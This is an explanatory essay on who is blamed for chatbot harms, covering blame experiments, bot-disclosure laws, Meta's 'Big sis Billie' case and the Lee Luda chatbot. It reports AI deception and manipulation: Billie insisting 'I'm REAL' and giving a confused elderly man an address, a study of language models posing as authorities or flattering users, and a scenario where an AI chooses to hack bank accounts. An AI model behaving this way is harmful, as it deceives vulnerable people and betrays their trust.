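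The sample limits what anyone can infer from these percentages. Of the 56 stories, about 22 named Twitter users and nine or ten named Microsoft. The stories were not a random sample, because the researchers chose outlets that people in Spain read and left out newspapers that ran only one story. Even a random sample of that size from a much larger pool would give the 40% a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The researchers also date their collection from April 2016, a week after Tay's first shutdown, so the earliest reports may be missing. High agreement among coders shows that they applied the categories alike, but it doesn't show what readers came to believe. Without a similar count for a scripted bot, such as Ashley Madison's, nobody can tell whether Tay's learning led reporters to treat Microsoft more kindly.

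### Robots that act on their own

Experiments can separate causes that news coverage mixes together, and some predate Tay. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants working beside it. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot any less. The experiment did not concern the robot's manufacturer.

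Furlough, Stokes and Gillan later found something similar. According to NC State, participants usually blamed the robot when they learned that it was autonomous and a human was only monitoring it. Gillan wondered whether employers would want robots that people could blame for errors, since this might make it harder to hold staff accountable.

Most such experiments use written stories, and people might judge a robot differently if they met one. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted participants' scores in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, some accused it of lying or cheating, and 65% said afterwards that it was at least partly to blame. Those who blamed the robot may also have blamed the people who built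 or ran it.

Whether a bot acts autonomously is also separate from whether it learns. Ashley Madison's "engager" bots contacted men without anyone's approval, although people had written every line. A bot that learns could still have an employee approve each reply.

### Programmed or learned

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only whether a chatbot's words came from a script or from its users. It would be easy to have each participant read one of the three versions of the pharmacy case and rate separately how much each party is to blame.

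The closest experimental work is *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021), which begins by showing that consumers forgive a brand's error more readily when an algorithm made it than when a person did. In one study, 403 adults read about an investment firm. Among those who read that it had lost customers' money, the firm's average rating was 4.55 if an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 if a manager had. In another, 157 people read that a retailer's charity campaign had used the phrase "Chinese Virus", and could then donate part of their 150 cents of pay through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

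Srinivasan and Abi then found that consumers responded more negatively to a brand when the algorithm that failed used machine learning than when it did not. Their explanation is that learning looks like thinking, so people see a learning algorithm as more able to intend and act, hold it more responsible for the harm, and then think worse of the company behind it. Consumers were also less forgiving when the algorithm had human features or did an interactive task, and both are often true of chatbots. In *Sorry, Siri*, from the McCombs School of Business, Srinivasan cites Tay as an example of the risk a company takes when it gives a program a name and a personality.

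If the result holds for chatbots, a company has little to gain with its customers by explaining that its bot learned the offending words. But Srinivasan and Abi measured attitudes to a brand, and customers can think less of a company without blaming it. "Machine learning" also covers both a bot like Tay and a model that stops learning after training, so the comparison cannot show whether people distinguish between them.

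Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, asked participants to explain their judgments in their own words. Participants often described an AI as programmed, and therefore as not having meant any harm. They saw humans as acting intentionally, and judged them either fully responsible or guilty only of a mistake. Being programmed thus served as an excuse for the AI. Deborah Johnson would argue that responsibility should then fall on whoever programmed it, but people who excuse the AI do not necessarily blame its programmers.

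*Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) describes an experiment based on seven events from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge had picked mostly light-skinned winners. The researchers varied whether the bad outcome occurred and whether the text included information about the algorithm. Even when the outcome was bad, only 43.5% of participants were sure that a moral violation had taken place. The bad outcome made the AI's conduct seem more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, the programmer or the users. Information about the algorithm made people readier to report a violation and, perhaps surprisingly, slightly more inclined to see a mind in the program.

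### Seeing a mind in the program

In most of these studies, people blame a program more when they see more mental abilities in it. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) tested this by giving 347 Americans a story about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis knows there is a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. In the simplest version, Jarvis has concepts such as potato and dollar but none of pollution or human health. In the middle version, it also understands pollution and human health, and can form and test hypotheses about what people think. The most advanced version also has something like emotions. Half the participants read that the water stayed clean, and the rest read that many people fell ill.

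People thought all three robots had acted about equally wrongly, but they blamed the simplest one much less than the other two, which they blamed about equally. The robot's abilities explained about 13% of the variation in blame and 35% of the variation in how aware of the risk people thought it was. Whether anybody fell ill made no significant difference to how people judged Jarvis.

Kneer and Stuart also conclude that people blame the company less when its robot is more sophisticated, but the evidence is thin. The robot's abilities explained less than 2% of the variation in blame for the company, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055, when the usual threshold is 0.05). The result also has a simpler explanation. Participants rated how much the company was to blame for having Jarvis manage the fields. Giving that job to a robot with no idea what pollution is is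 more careless, so participants may have been judging two different decisions by the company rather than moving blame from the company to the robot.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tried to change how much of a mind people saw in an AI program without changing what the program could do. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. They also rated the AI's mind on a seven-point scale that covered its ability to plan, intend and feel. Each extra point on that scale went with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 less for the company.

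That study could not show causation, so the second described the AI to some participants as a person. They read about a vaccine-distribution program as if it were Tay, a tall man of thirty who hikes, owns a dog and loves *Star Wars*. All 163 participants rated each party's blame separately from 1 to 7. The description raised the AI's blame by about two-thirds of a point. The other parties' ratings did not change significantly and, if anything, tended to go up.

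The third study went back to having participants, 101 in this case, divide 100% of the blame. An AI had shown a violent cartoon to a three-year-old, and some participants read that it was called Tony and liked playing the guitar. Tony received more of the blame than the nameless version and the company received less, each by about a third of a standard deviation. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction, and both results were just statistically significant (p = 0.04 and 0.045). Ordinary two-tailed tests would have doubled the p-values, making neither result significant. Even in this study, the company received more of the blame than the AI.

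Giving a program a hobby doesn't make it better at judging cartoons, and it doesn't excuse the company. If a company can reduce its share of the blame this way, it has a reason to make its chatbot charming, although Srinivasan and Abi's results suggest that the charm would make customers think less of the company when something went wrong.

### Chatbots that run on language models

The newest studies concern language models. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants' answers about who was responsible depended on how the model manipulated the user. When a model posed as an authority, 22 people held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a model hid how it reached its answer, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. When it flattered the user excessively, 6 people blamed the user, one of them because users "just blindly trust" the model.

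The counts are small, so the difference between 13 and 11 means little. But the shift between the first two scenarios makes sense. People may suppose that somebody at a company decided to give the chatbot an expert's manner, while its hidden reasoning seems to belong to the model. If so, they distinguish roughly between scripted and learned behaviour within a single product, by guessing which parts somebody chose.

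Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, distinguished between the code, the programmers and the company's stakeholders when they explained who was responsible for an error. One participant thought making up an entire article was much worse than mixing up a time zone. The study cites earlier research on robots, which found that a robot kept more of people's trust if it accepted the fault ("There was a failure in my speech module") than if it blamed something else. A company therefore has a commercial reason to let its chatbot apologise in the first person, though a customer may be pleased by such an apology without learning who could have prevented the error.

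Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on a story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. The second experiment varied who chose what:

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
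| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Blame depended on who chose the crime. If the AI chose the hacking, whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. The last row is a little disturbing, because the user received nearly half of the possible blame even though the AI had made every important decision.

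In the third experiment, the roles were swapped, so an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack. The person's blame was about 94 and the AI's about 26. In the original version, where the person gave the instruction and the AI chose to hack, the AI received 74 and the person 50. People blamed the AI less than a human in both roles, but still judged it harshly for hacking.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants put the developer's blame at around 80 in both versions, although the first is recklessness and the second only negligence. Adding the developer barely changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had only asked for money.

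In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Listing more parties can therefore reduce the blame one of them receives, even when each is rated on a separate scale and the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. A company might also receive less blame if a diagram showed its system as many components and suppliers, but Carro and Lagnado did not test that.

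### Whether blame for the bot spares the company

Blaming the bot does not seem to take much blame away from the company when people can blame each as much as they like. In Shank and DeSanti's experiment, participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong after a bad outcome, but their judgments of the organisation did not change. When Joo's participants rated the AI and the company separately, they blamed the humanlike AI more but did not blame the company less. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed both the developer and the AI heavily. In Srinivasan and Abi's account, a program that seems more responsible even makes consumers think worse of the brand. The main contrary evidence, the result for Jarvis's owner, was weak and has another explanation.

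The company's share of the blame falls when people must divide a fixed total. This is partly arithmetic, because if the shares must add up to 100, any blame the AI gains must come from somebody else. But arithmetic doesn't explain why the company lost share in Joo's studies, rather than the programmer or the government. American juries often have to divide fault into percentages, so people face this kind of question outside the laboratory too.

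A court, however, cannot assign a percentage of fault to the program, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the program's share when the program is excluded. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from four: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Whether they did so had little to do with how human they thought the AI systems in their own lives were. This need not contradict Joo, who asked about the AI in the story.

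The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again. Three jurors had begun with identical figures for the leaked manuscript, and their second answers show what can happen:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One juror's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another's | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
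| The third's | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first of these jurors gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second kept the other parties' shares in proportion by multiplying each by 100 / (100 − a), where a was the AI's share. The third reduced the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's.

Nguyen and colleagues call it leakage when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. By the stricter standard, under which the deployer should absorb the whole share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). But that standard also counts jurors who kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions. After allowing for this rescaling, leakage remained in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people shifted blame away from the company, though it may still be somewhat too high. Some jurors would have changed their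 numbers on a second attempt anyway, and no group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

Where the blame shifts matters to the victim, because her own share of fault reduces her compensation and a user may be unable to pay. Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a deployer and a user have both been careless, the victim should be able to collect the full amount they owe her from either one. That would protect her if the user had no money, but it would not have helped in the 23 answers where, by the stricter count, blame shifted from the AI to the victim alone.

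## Telling users it is a bot: disclosure rules and their limits, 2018 to 2026

In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, some mock jurors put more blame on the victim once they could no longer blame the AI. A company that labels its chatbot can encourage this by arguing that the victim knew she was talking to a program. To protect users, legislatures have required such labels on a growing number of chatbots since 2018. It is far from clear that a label should also protect the company.

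### What a label tells the user

A label telling users that they are talking to a bot can end a deception. For example, a man who knows that an Ashley Madison "Angel" is a program will not pay to meet her. A label is also supposed to help people make informed decisions about a system's output and keep them from relying on it too much, according to the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the EU's rule.

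Telling users that a chatbot is artificial can end a deception, but they need different information to judge how far to trust it. The customer who asked the pharmacy's chatbot about ibuprofen probably knew that it was a chatbot. She may even have trusted it for that reason, since checking one drug against a list of others sounds like a job for a computer. She needed to know that it sometimes gave false answers about blood thinners. The main disclosure laws require companies to reveal that a chatbot is artificial, but hardly ever what it gets wrong. A California rule comes closest to an exception, requiring companies to warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

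### Who must disclose, and when

The first of these laws was California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), or SB 1001, which has applied since July 2019. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. *Section 1702* (2025) sets out the required notices, and *Section 1703* sets out the penalties. California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, followed in January 2026. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026.

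| Law | Who must disclose | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 (California) | Whoever uses the bot | No set time | None of its own |
| New York's companion law | The operator of the companion | At the start, though not more than once a day, and every three hours in a continuing conversation | Up to $15,000 a day |
| SB 243 (California) | The operator of the companion platform | For adults, if a reasonable person would be misled; for users it knows are minors, always, with a reminder every three hours | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
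| Article 50(1) (EU) | The provider, roughly the developer | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 1001 forbids people to use a bot with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if they also mean to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Ashley Madison would have met every condition, since its bots misled men about a woman's interest in order to sell credits. An insurance company that gave its bot a human name and face but told customers the truth about its policies would probably not meet them. Microsoft would not have met them with Tay either, because Tay wasn't selling anything.

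Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under SB 1001 but can still be liable under other laws. According to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, people who have been deceived cannot sue directly under SB 1001 but may be able to use the state's unfair competition law. The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) would have added a duty for people whose bots communicate with others autonomously, but a committee held the bill back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

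### The European rule

Article 50 covers AI systems that interact directly with people, whatever the system's purpose, and nobody has to prove an intention to mislead. The provider must build the notice into the system. In the pharmacy case, the provider would be the software firm, not the pharmacy chain, which makes sense if the firm controls what appears on the screen.

The dates have confused people because the EU amended the act at the last moment. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed several deadlines but not the start of Article 50, according to the law firm COBALT. The only delay within Article 50 was to a different duty, to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which began on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the delay did not apply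 to chatbots.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that its transparency guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The guidelines are advice to regulators and companies, and a court could read Article 50 differently.

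Under the guidelines, a company cannot satisfy Article 50 by mentioning the bot only in its terms and conditions, which would rule out what Ashley Madison did. Calling the program an "assistant" is not enough either. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders where the risk is greater, such as in health advice or with companion bots that people may become attached to. It also expects the system to say what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about this.

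A provider need not tell users that they are dealing with an AI if this is already obvious. The Commission reads this exception as covering only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. The exception covers a coding tool for professional programmers but not a helpdesk chatbot, because a customer may mistake the chatbot's replies for a person's.

The Commission also wants people dealing with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as making bookings, to be told on whose behalf it acts. This could do more for accountability than the label itself, because someone harmed by a program gains little from knowing that it is a program unless she also knows who is behind it.

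### Scripted bots and the new laws

The four laws apply in the same way to bots whose models are fixed after training and bots that keep learning. A company cannot avoid the duty to disclose by showing that its bot learned its words from strangers.

Scripted bots fall fairly easily under SB 1001, which covers any automated account whose posts are not substantially the work of a person. Article 50 applies only to AI systems, and the Commission excludes simple automated replies such as "rule-based quick message answers". The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines AI as a system that uses model inference, which means it computes its output from a model of its data. SB 243 covers only systems that infer from their input how to respond and that adapt to the user.

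Ashley Madison's engagers, which took their opening lines from a list, would probably fall outside all three of the newer laws, as would an employee who typed the same lines under a woman's name. The men they deceived would then be protected only by the older law on deceptive practices, which the FTC used against the company. Legislators would have done better to ask whether a person could mistake the program for a human being than to ask how the program works. They could still have exempted out-of-office emails, since nobody takes them for conversation.

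### Companions and reminders

The New York law covers AI companions, which it defines as programs that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Both New York's and California's companion laws exclude bots used only for customer service, so neither would cover the pharmacy's chatbot.

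New York and California both require more than labels. New York law requires a companion chatbot to have a way to detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and refer them to a crisis service. In California, an operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must take reasonable measures to stop the bot from telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services. Because these duties change how the bot behaves, they can protect people who keep using it after seeing the label.

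An earlier, stricter draft of SB 243 required a notice at the start of every conversation and a reminder every three hours for all users, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It also required operators to take steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The legislature dropped the rule on rewards and kept the automatic reminders only for users the operator knows are minors, which gives operators a reason not to find out how old their users are.

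Only the attorney general can seek penalties under New York's AI companion law, whereas California's lets injured users sue for themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A private suit is more useful to a victim, since penalties go to the state, but an attorney general can act before anybody has been hurt.

Other states are following. Maine has passed a law on telling people that a chatbot is not human, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes broader activity among the states. One bill in the New York Legislature would go further than labels, with a clause against contracts that shift a chatbot operator's liability to users in exchange for access.

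### What disclosure costs a company

Companies have a commercial reason to make the disclosure hard to notice. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

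Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Their judgment may have been unfair, because the bot sold well when customers didn't know what it was. But customers are entitled to refuse an offer for a poor reason, and a company that hides a fact because customers would act on it is making their decision for them.

Disclosure reduced sales less among customers with experience of AI. This suggests that it may reduce sales less now than in 2019, because far more people use AI. The loss was also smaller when the disclosure came later, so the timing required by law matters. Article 50 requires the notice by the first interaction. SB 1001 requires a clear and conspicuous notice but sets no time for it, so a company might try to delay it until the customer has nearly decided to buy.

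Other experiments suggest that labels do less to make people doubt what they read. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message arguing for or against a public policy. Telling people that an AI had written the message did not significantly affect how much it changed their views, even though nearly all of them believed the label. The label on a pharmacy's chatbot might likewise do little to make customers question its advice, although reading an argument about policy is very different from having a conversation about one's own back pain.

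Labels may have more effect on feelings. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written responses made people feel more heard than responses written by other people, but people felt less heard when they thought a response came from an AI. Companies that make companion chatbots therefore have the same motive to avoid disclosure as sellers of loans or insurance, since users who feel heard are likely to come back.

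None of these experiments tested the reminder that New York now requires every three hours, which may go to someone who has talked to the same companion for months. The reminder could weaken the attachment of a user who mistakes the companion for a person, but probably not that of a user who has known all along that it is a program and has become fond of it anyway. The Commission worries about "banner blindness", the tendency to overlook a notice that appears too often.

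### Big sis Billie

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, left his home in New Jersey to visit a woman in New York who was actually a Facebook Messenger chatbot called "Big sis Billie". Horwitz (2025) tells the story in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcripts and interviews with the family.

Meta created the Billie persona itself, although users create most of the personas on its platforms. In 2023 it had introduced an earlier version with the celebrity Kendall Jenner, in which the persona was an older sister who gave advice. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke some years before, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. His first message to Billie was the letter "T", apparently a typing error. According to his daughter Julie, every message Billie sent him after that was flirtatious.

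Bue told the bot that he had had a stroke and was confused. He had not asked for a romance, and when the bot wrote that it had feelings beyond "sisterly love", he suggested waiting until they had met. The bot proposed a meeting. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

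His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. The police told the family they could not stop him. He fell near a car park while hurrying to the station in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

Meta displayed a notice at the top of the conversation with its chatbot Billie that read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The bot's first few messages pushed this notice off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name, but a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the bot's picture.

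Meta had also written rules about what its chatbots could say. Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) describes an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the bots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist.

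Meta's document allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A bot could also tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". It could write that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, if it added that this was untrue. Courts have begun to consider whether such a disclaimer defeats a defamation claim. The document did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

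Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children and called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". It did not change the rules that let bots give false information or engage in romantic roleplay with adults.

A language model generated the sentence "I'm REAL" for Bue, and presumably nobody at Meta wrote it. The company may not have expected that sentence or thought of a man in his condition reading it, but it cannot easily say that it had no occasion to think about such things. Horwitz reports that its standards suggest deflecting a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift by showing her holding an enormous fish. People who plan in that much detail could have added a rule that a bot must not claim to be human. The missing rule looks less like an oversight if Reuters's sources are right.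 Current and former employees told Reuters that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on keeping users engaged, and two people said that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

Meta's responsibility for the deception is clearer than its responsibility for the death. Meta could easily have predicted that some of its users would be old, lonely or confused, and that some of them would go out to find a bot that claimed to be a woman and gave them an address. No one could have predicted an accident at that car park, and Bue could also have fallen on the way to the shops. If it is enough that Meta could expect some harm, it bears some blame for what happened on the journey. If it had to be able to foresee this kind of accident, it is to blame for luring a confused man out of his house, but his death was bad luck.

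Four months after Bue died, a Reuters reporter found that Billie was still suggesting dates, this time at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan, and that Meta's personas were still claiming to be real.

### When the bot contradicts its label

Meta could argue that it told Bue that Billie was a bot. The notice at the start of the chat was accurate, and the letters "AI" stayed on the screen. Julie recognised this as soon as she saw the messages.

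Still, a notice is much less effective when the same company's product contradicts it. Suppose a menu warns that any dish may contain nuts, and a customer with an allergy reads the warning and asks the waiter about the soup. If the waiter assures her that it has none, the restaurant can't defend itself by pointing to the menu, because she asked about the soup and got a definite answer. Bue did much the same, more than once. The bot's answer was more specific than the label and came later, while he was making up his mind.

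The best argument on the other side comes from people who use these bots for stories. Someone who has asked a program to play a sea captain may ask the captain whether he is real and want him to stay in character. A bot that stopped each time to say it was a language model would spoil the game for a user who was never deceived. The user already knows from the label that the conversation is fiction, as he would from the cover of a novel.

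A developer can respect this without letting its bots lie to people like Bue. He had not asked for a story, he had mentioned his stroke and his confusion, and he kept asking the same question, which players rarely need to do. The Commission's test, whether the conversation suggests that the person is confused, would distinguish the two cases fairly well. A model will sometimes misapply it, but wrongly breaking character spoils a scene for a minute, which is less harmful than deceiving a confused person. A bot can also stay in a story without following its denial with a street address that the user could try to visit.

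The four laws would each have treated Billie differently, but none applied. Three were not yet in force when Bue died, and he lived in New Jersey. SB 1001 would not have helped him even if it had applied, because the bot was not trying to sell him anything or win his vote. New York's law would have required a notice at the start of the conversation, which he had. Its reminders, required after three hours of continuous talk, would probably not have helped either, because his whole conversation with Billie ran to about a thousand words, which take a few minutes to read.

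SB 243 would require Meta to give an adult a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled. Meta could argue that a reasonable person would have noticed the label, and that Bue missed it because he was ill. A lawyer for the family would answer that "I'm REAL" could mislead anyone. The European rule would protect him better, because a provider whose bot is open to the general public has to take old and disabled people into account. If Billie had said that it was real to a user in Europe after August 2026, Meta would have gone against the Commission's guidance that a bot must say it is a bot when asked.

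### Whether an informed user takes on the risk

If the label is clear and nothing contradicts it, some people would say that the user has accepted the risk. Matthias's candle example supports this view, because a buyer who has read the instructions takes over responsibility for using the candle properly. Adults may also choose things that are bad for them. A widower who knows that his companion is a program, and prefers it to an evening alone, can reasonably object if a legislature forbids it. And if companies had to pay for every false sentence a chatbot produced, whatever they had told the user, they might withdraw services that many people use sensibly.

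This argument works only for risks that the user understands. The candle's instructions tell the buyer exactly what to avoid and how, but a notice that some messages may be inaccurate does not tell the pharmacy's customer which ones, and she asked the bot because she didn't know the answer. If she has to check every reply with a pharmacist, she might as well ask the pharmacist in the first place.

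A vague warning transfers little of the risk, but making it more precise creates evidence that the company foresaw the harm and could have prevented it. If the software firm knows enough to warn customers that its bot gives unsafe advice about blood thinners, it usually knows enough to stop the bot from answering questions about them. Even Meta's brief notice that messages might be "inappropriate" shows that the company expected some inappropriate messages.

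Some risks remain after a company has done what it reasonably can. A model will always produce a few false answers that no filter catches, and a chatbot that plays a frightening villain for a novelist may frighten her. An informed user seems to take on part of these risks, provided that she could understand the warning and had a real choice. These conditions exclude Bue, and probably also people who can reach a company or public office only through its chatbot.

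The legislatures have mostly refused to let disclosure excuse a company from its other legal duties. Under both Californian laws, the duty to disclose adds to those duties, and SB 243 states that it does not relieve an operator of any of them. The Commission likewise advises that meeting Article 50 does not make a system or its output lawful. A court can therefore still find that a company was careless in its other duties, even if it labelled its bot.

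A user also cannot accept a risk for someone else. The label on Tay's profile may have weakened the complaints of people who chose to talk to the bot, but not the complaint of Zoë Quinn, who had not chosen to.

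## Language-model chatbots, 2021 to 2026: trained in advance, steered by written choices

Meta's Billie ran on a language model, as most new chatbots do. Nobody scripts such a chatbot's replies in advance, and it doesn't learn in the usual sense, because its weights stay fixed between updates. But people still make many decisions about it, most of them in writing, and those decisions are the natural place to look for someone to blame.

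The developer collects an enormous amount of text and trains a model to predict it. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers, so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. Whoever runs the chatbot adds a system prompt, filters inputs or outputs, and may let the product keep notes on past chats. Staff watch how the chatbot behaves, and the developer occasionally replaces the model with a new version.

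| Stage | What it can cause | What record it leaves | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Prejudice, falsehoods or private details in replies | The data itself and notes on where it came from, if the developer keeps them | The developer |
| Ratings | A general habit, such as flattery or excessive caution | Instructions to raters, the scores, and how much each kind of score counted | The developer, though raters or users supply the scores |
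| System prompt | A sudden change of tone or subject in every conversation | A short text with dated versions | The deployer, or a developer that runs its own chatbot |
| Filters | Harmful replies that get through, or harmless ones that don't | Word lists, settings and a log of blocked replies | Either company |
| Memory of past chats | Replies that differ between users and drift over time | Stored notes or conversations | Whoever runs the product, and partly the user |
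| Monitoring | Early or late discovery of a fault | Logs, complaints and alerts | Whoever runs the product |
| Updates | New faults in a product that people already rely on | Version history, test results and approvals | The developer |

The software firm in the pharmacy case would probably buy its model from a larger developer. It would then have little control over the training data or the ratings, but it could write the system prompt, set the filters and read the logs.

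Records like these are less direct evidence than a script, which contains the harmful sentence itself. They document a developer's decisions, so somebody has to show that one of those decisions made the sentence likely.

### Lee Luda and the choice of data

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, presented as a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it within 20 days, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Luda called lesbians "disgusting" when a user asked about them. When a user asked what happens if someone is disabled, it replied, "They inevitably have to die", as Buaeri reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*.

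Scatter Lab also ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analyzed private chats that people submitted. The company trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 of these people. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database, and the program answered users by picking one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021). Luda's replies were therefore messages that real women had written to other people, perhaps about other things.

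Knowing who wrote the words is even less help than usual in deciding who is to blame here. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) quotes another remark about lesbians, "I really hate them, they look disgusting". Nobody has published the original message, and it could have been a complaint about insects. If so, the sentence became an insult only when the program selected it as an answer to a question about lesbians, and the woman who wrote it did nothing wrong.

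This may be why Scatter Lab's filters worked so badly. During beta testing, the company added a filter whenever it found a hateful expression, but a filter that looks for slurs will not stop the word "disgusting". Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, admitted that keyword filters cannot prevent every inappropriate conversation. Reading the whole database was unrealistic, since it would have taken one employee about fourteen working years at one message a second. But the company could have asked Luda a few hundred questions about lesbians, disabled people and Black people and read the answers in a day or two.

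Kim said he had expected the controversy, because the company knew from earlier services that people would abuse the bot. He said it was not a repeat of Tay, since Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations. He was right, but this weakens his company's defense. Microsoft could argue that strangers had changed its bot after release, while Luda's users had added nothing to the database from which it took its insults. Scatter Lab said the remarks did "not reflect the thoughts of our company". That was no doubt true, but the company had chosen the messages in the database. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, Lee Jae-woong, the former head of a ride-sharing firm, said Scatter Lab should have taken measures against hate speech before the launch.

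In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations. The penalty was for the company's use of personal data, not its chatbot's insults, and came to about 15 cents for each person whose messages it had used. Scatter Lab had relied on a clause about "new service development" in its privacy policies to justify using the messages. As Jo explained in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (2021), the commission held that nobody logging in to an app about love could have anticipated from that clause that a chatbot would use their messages.

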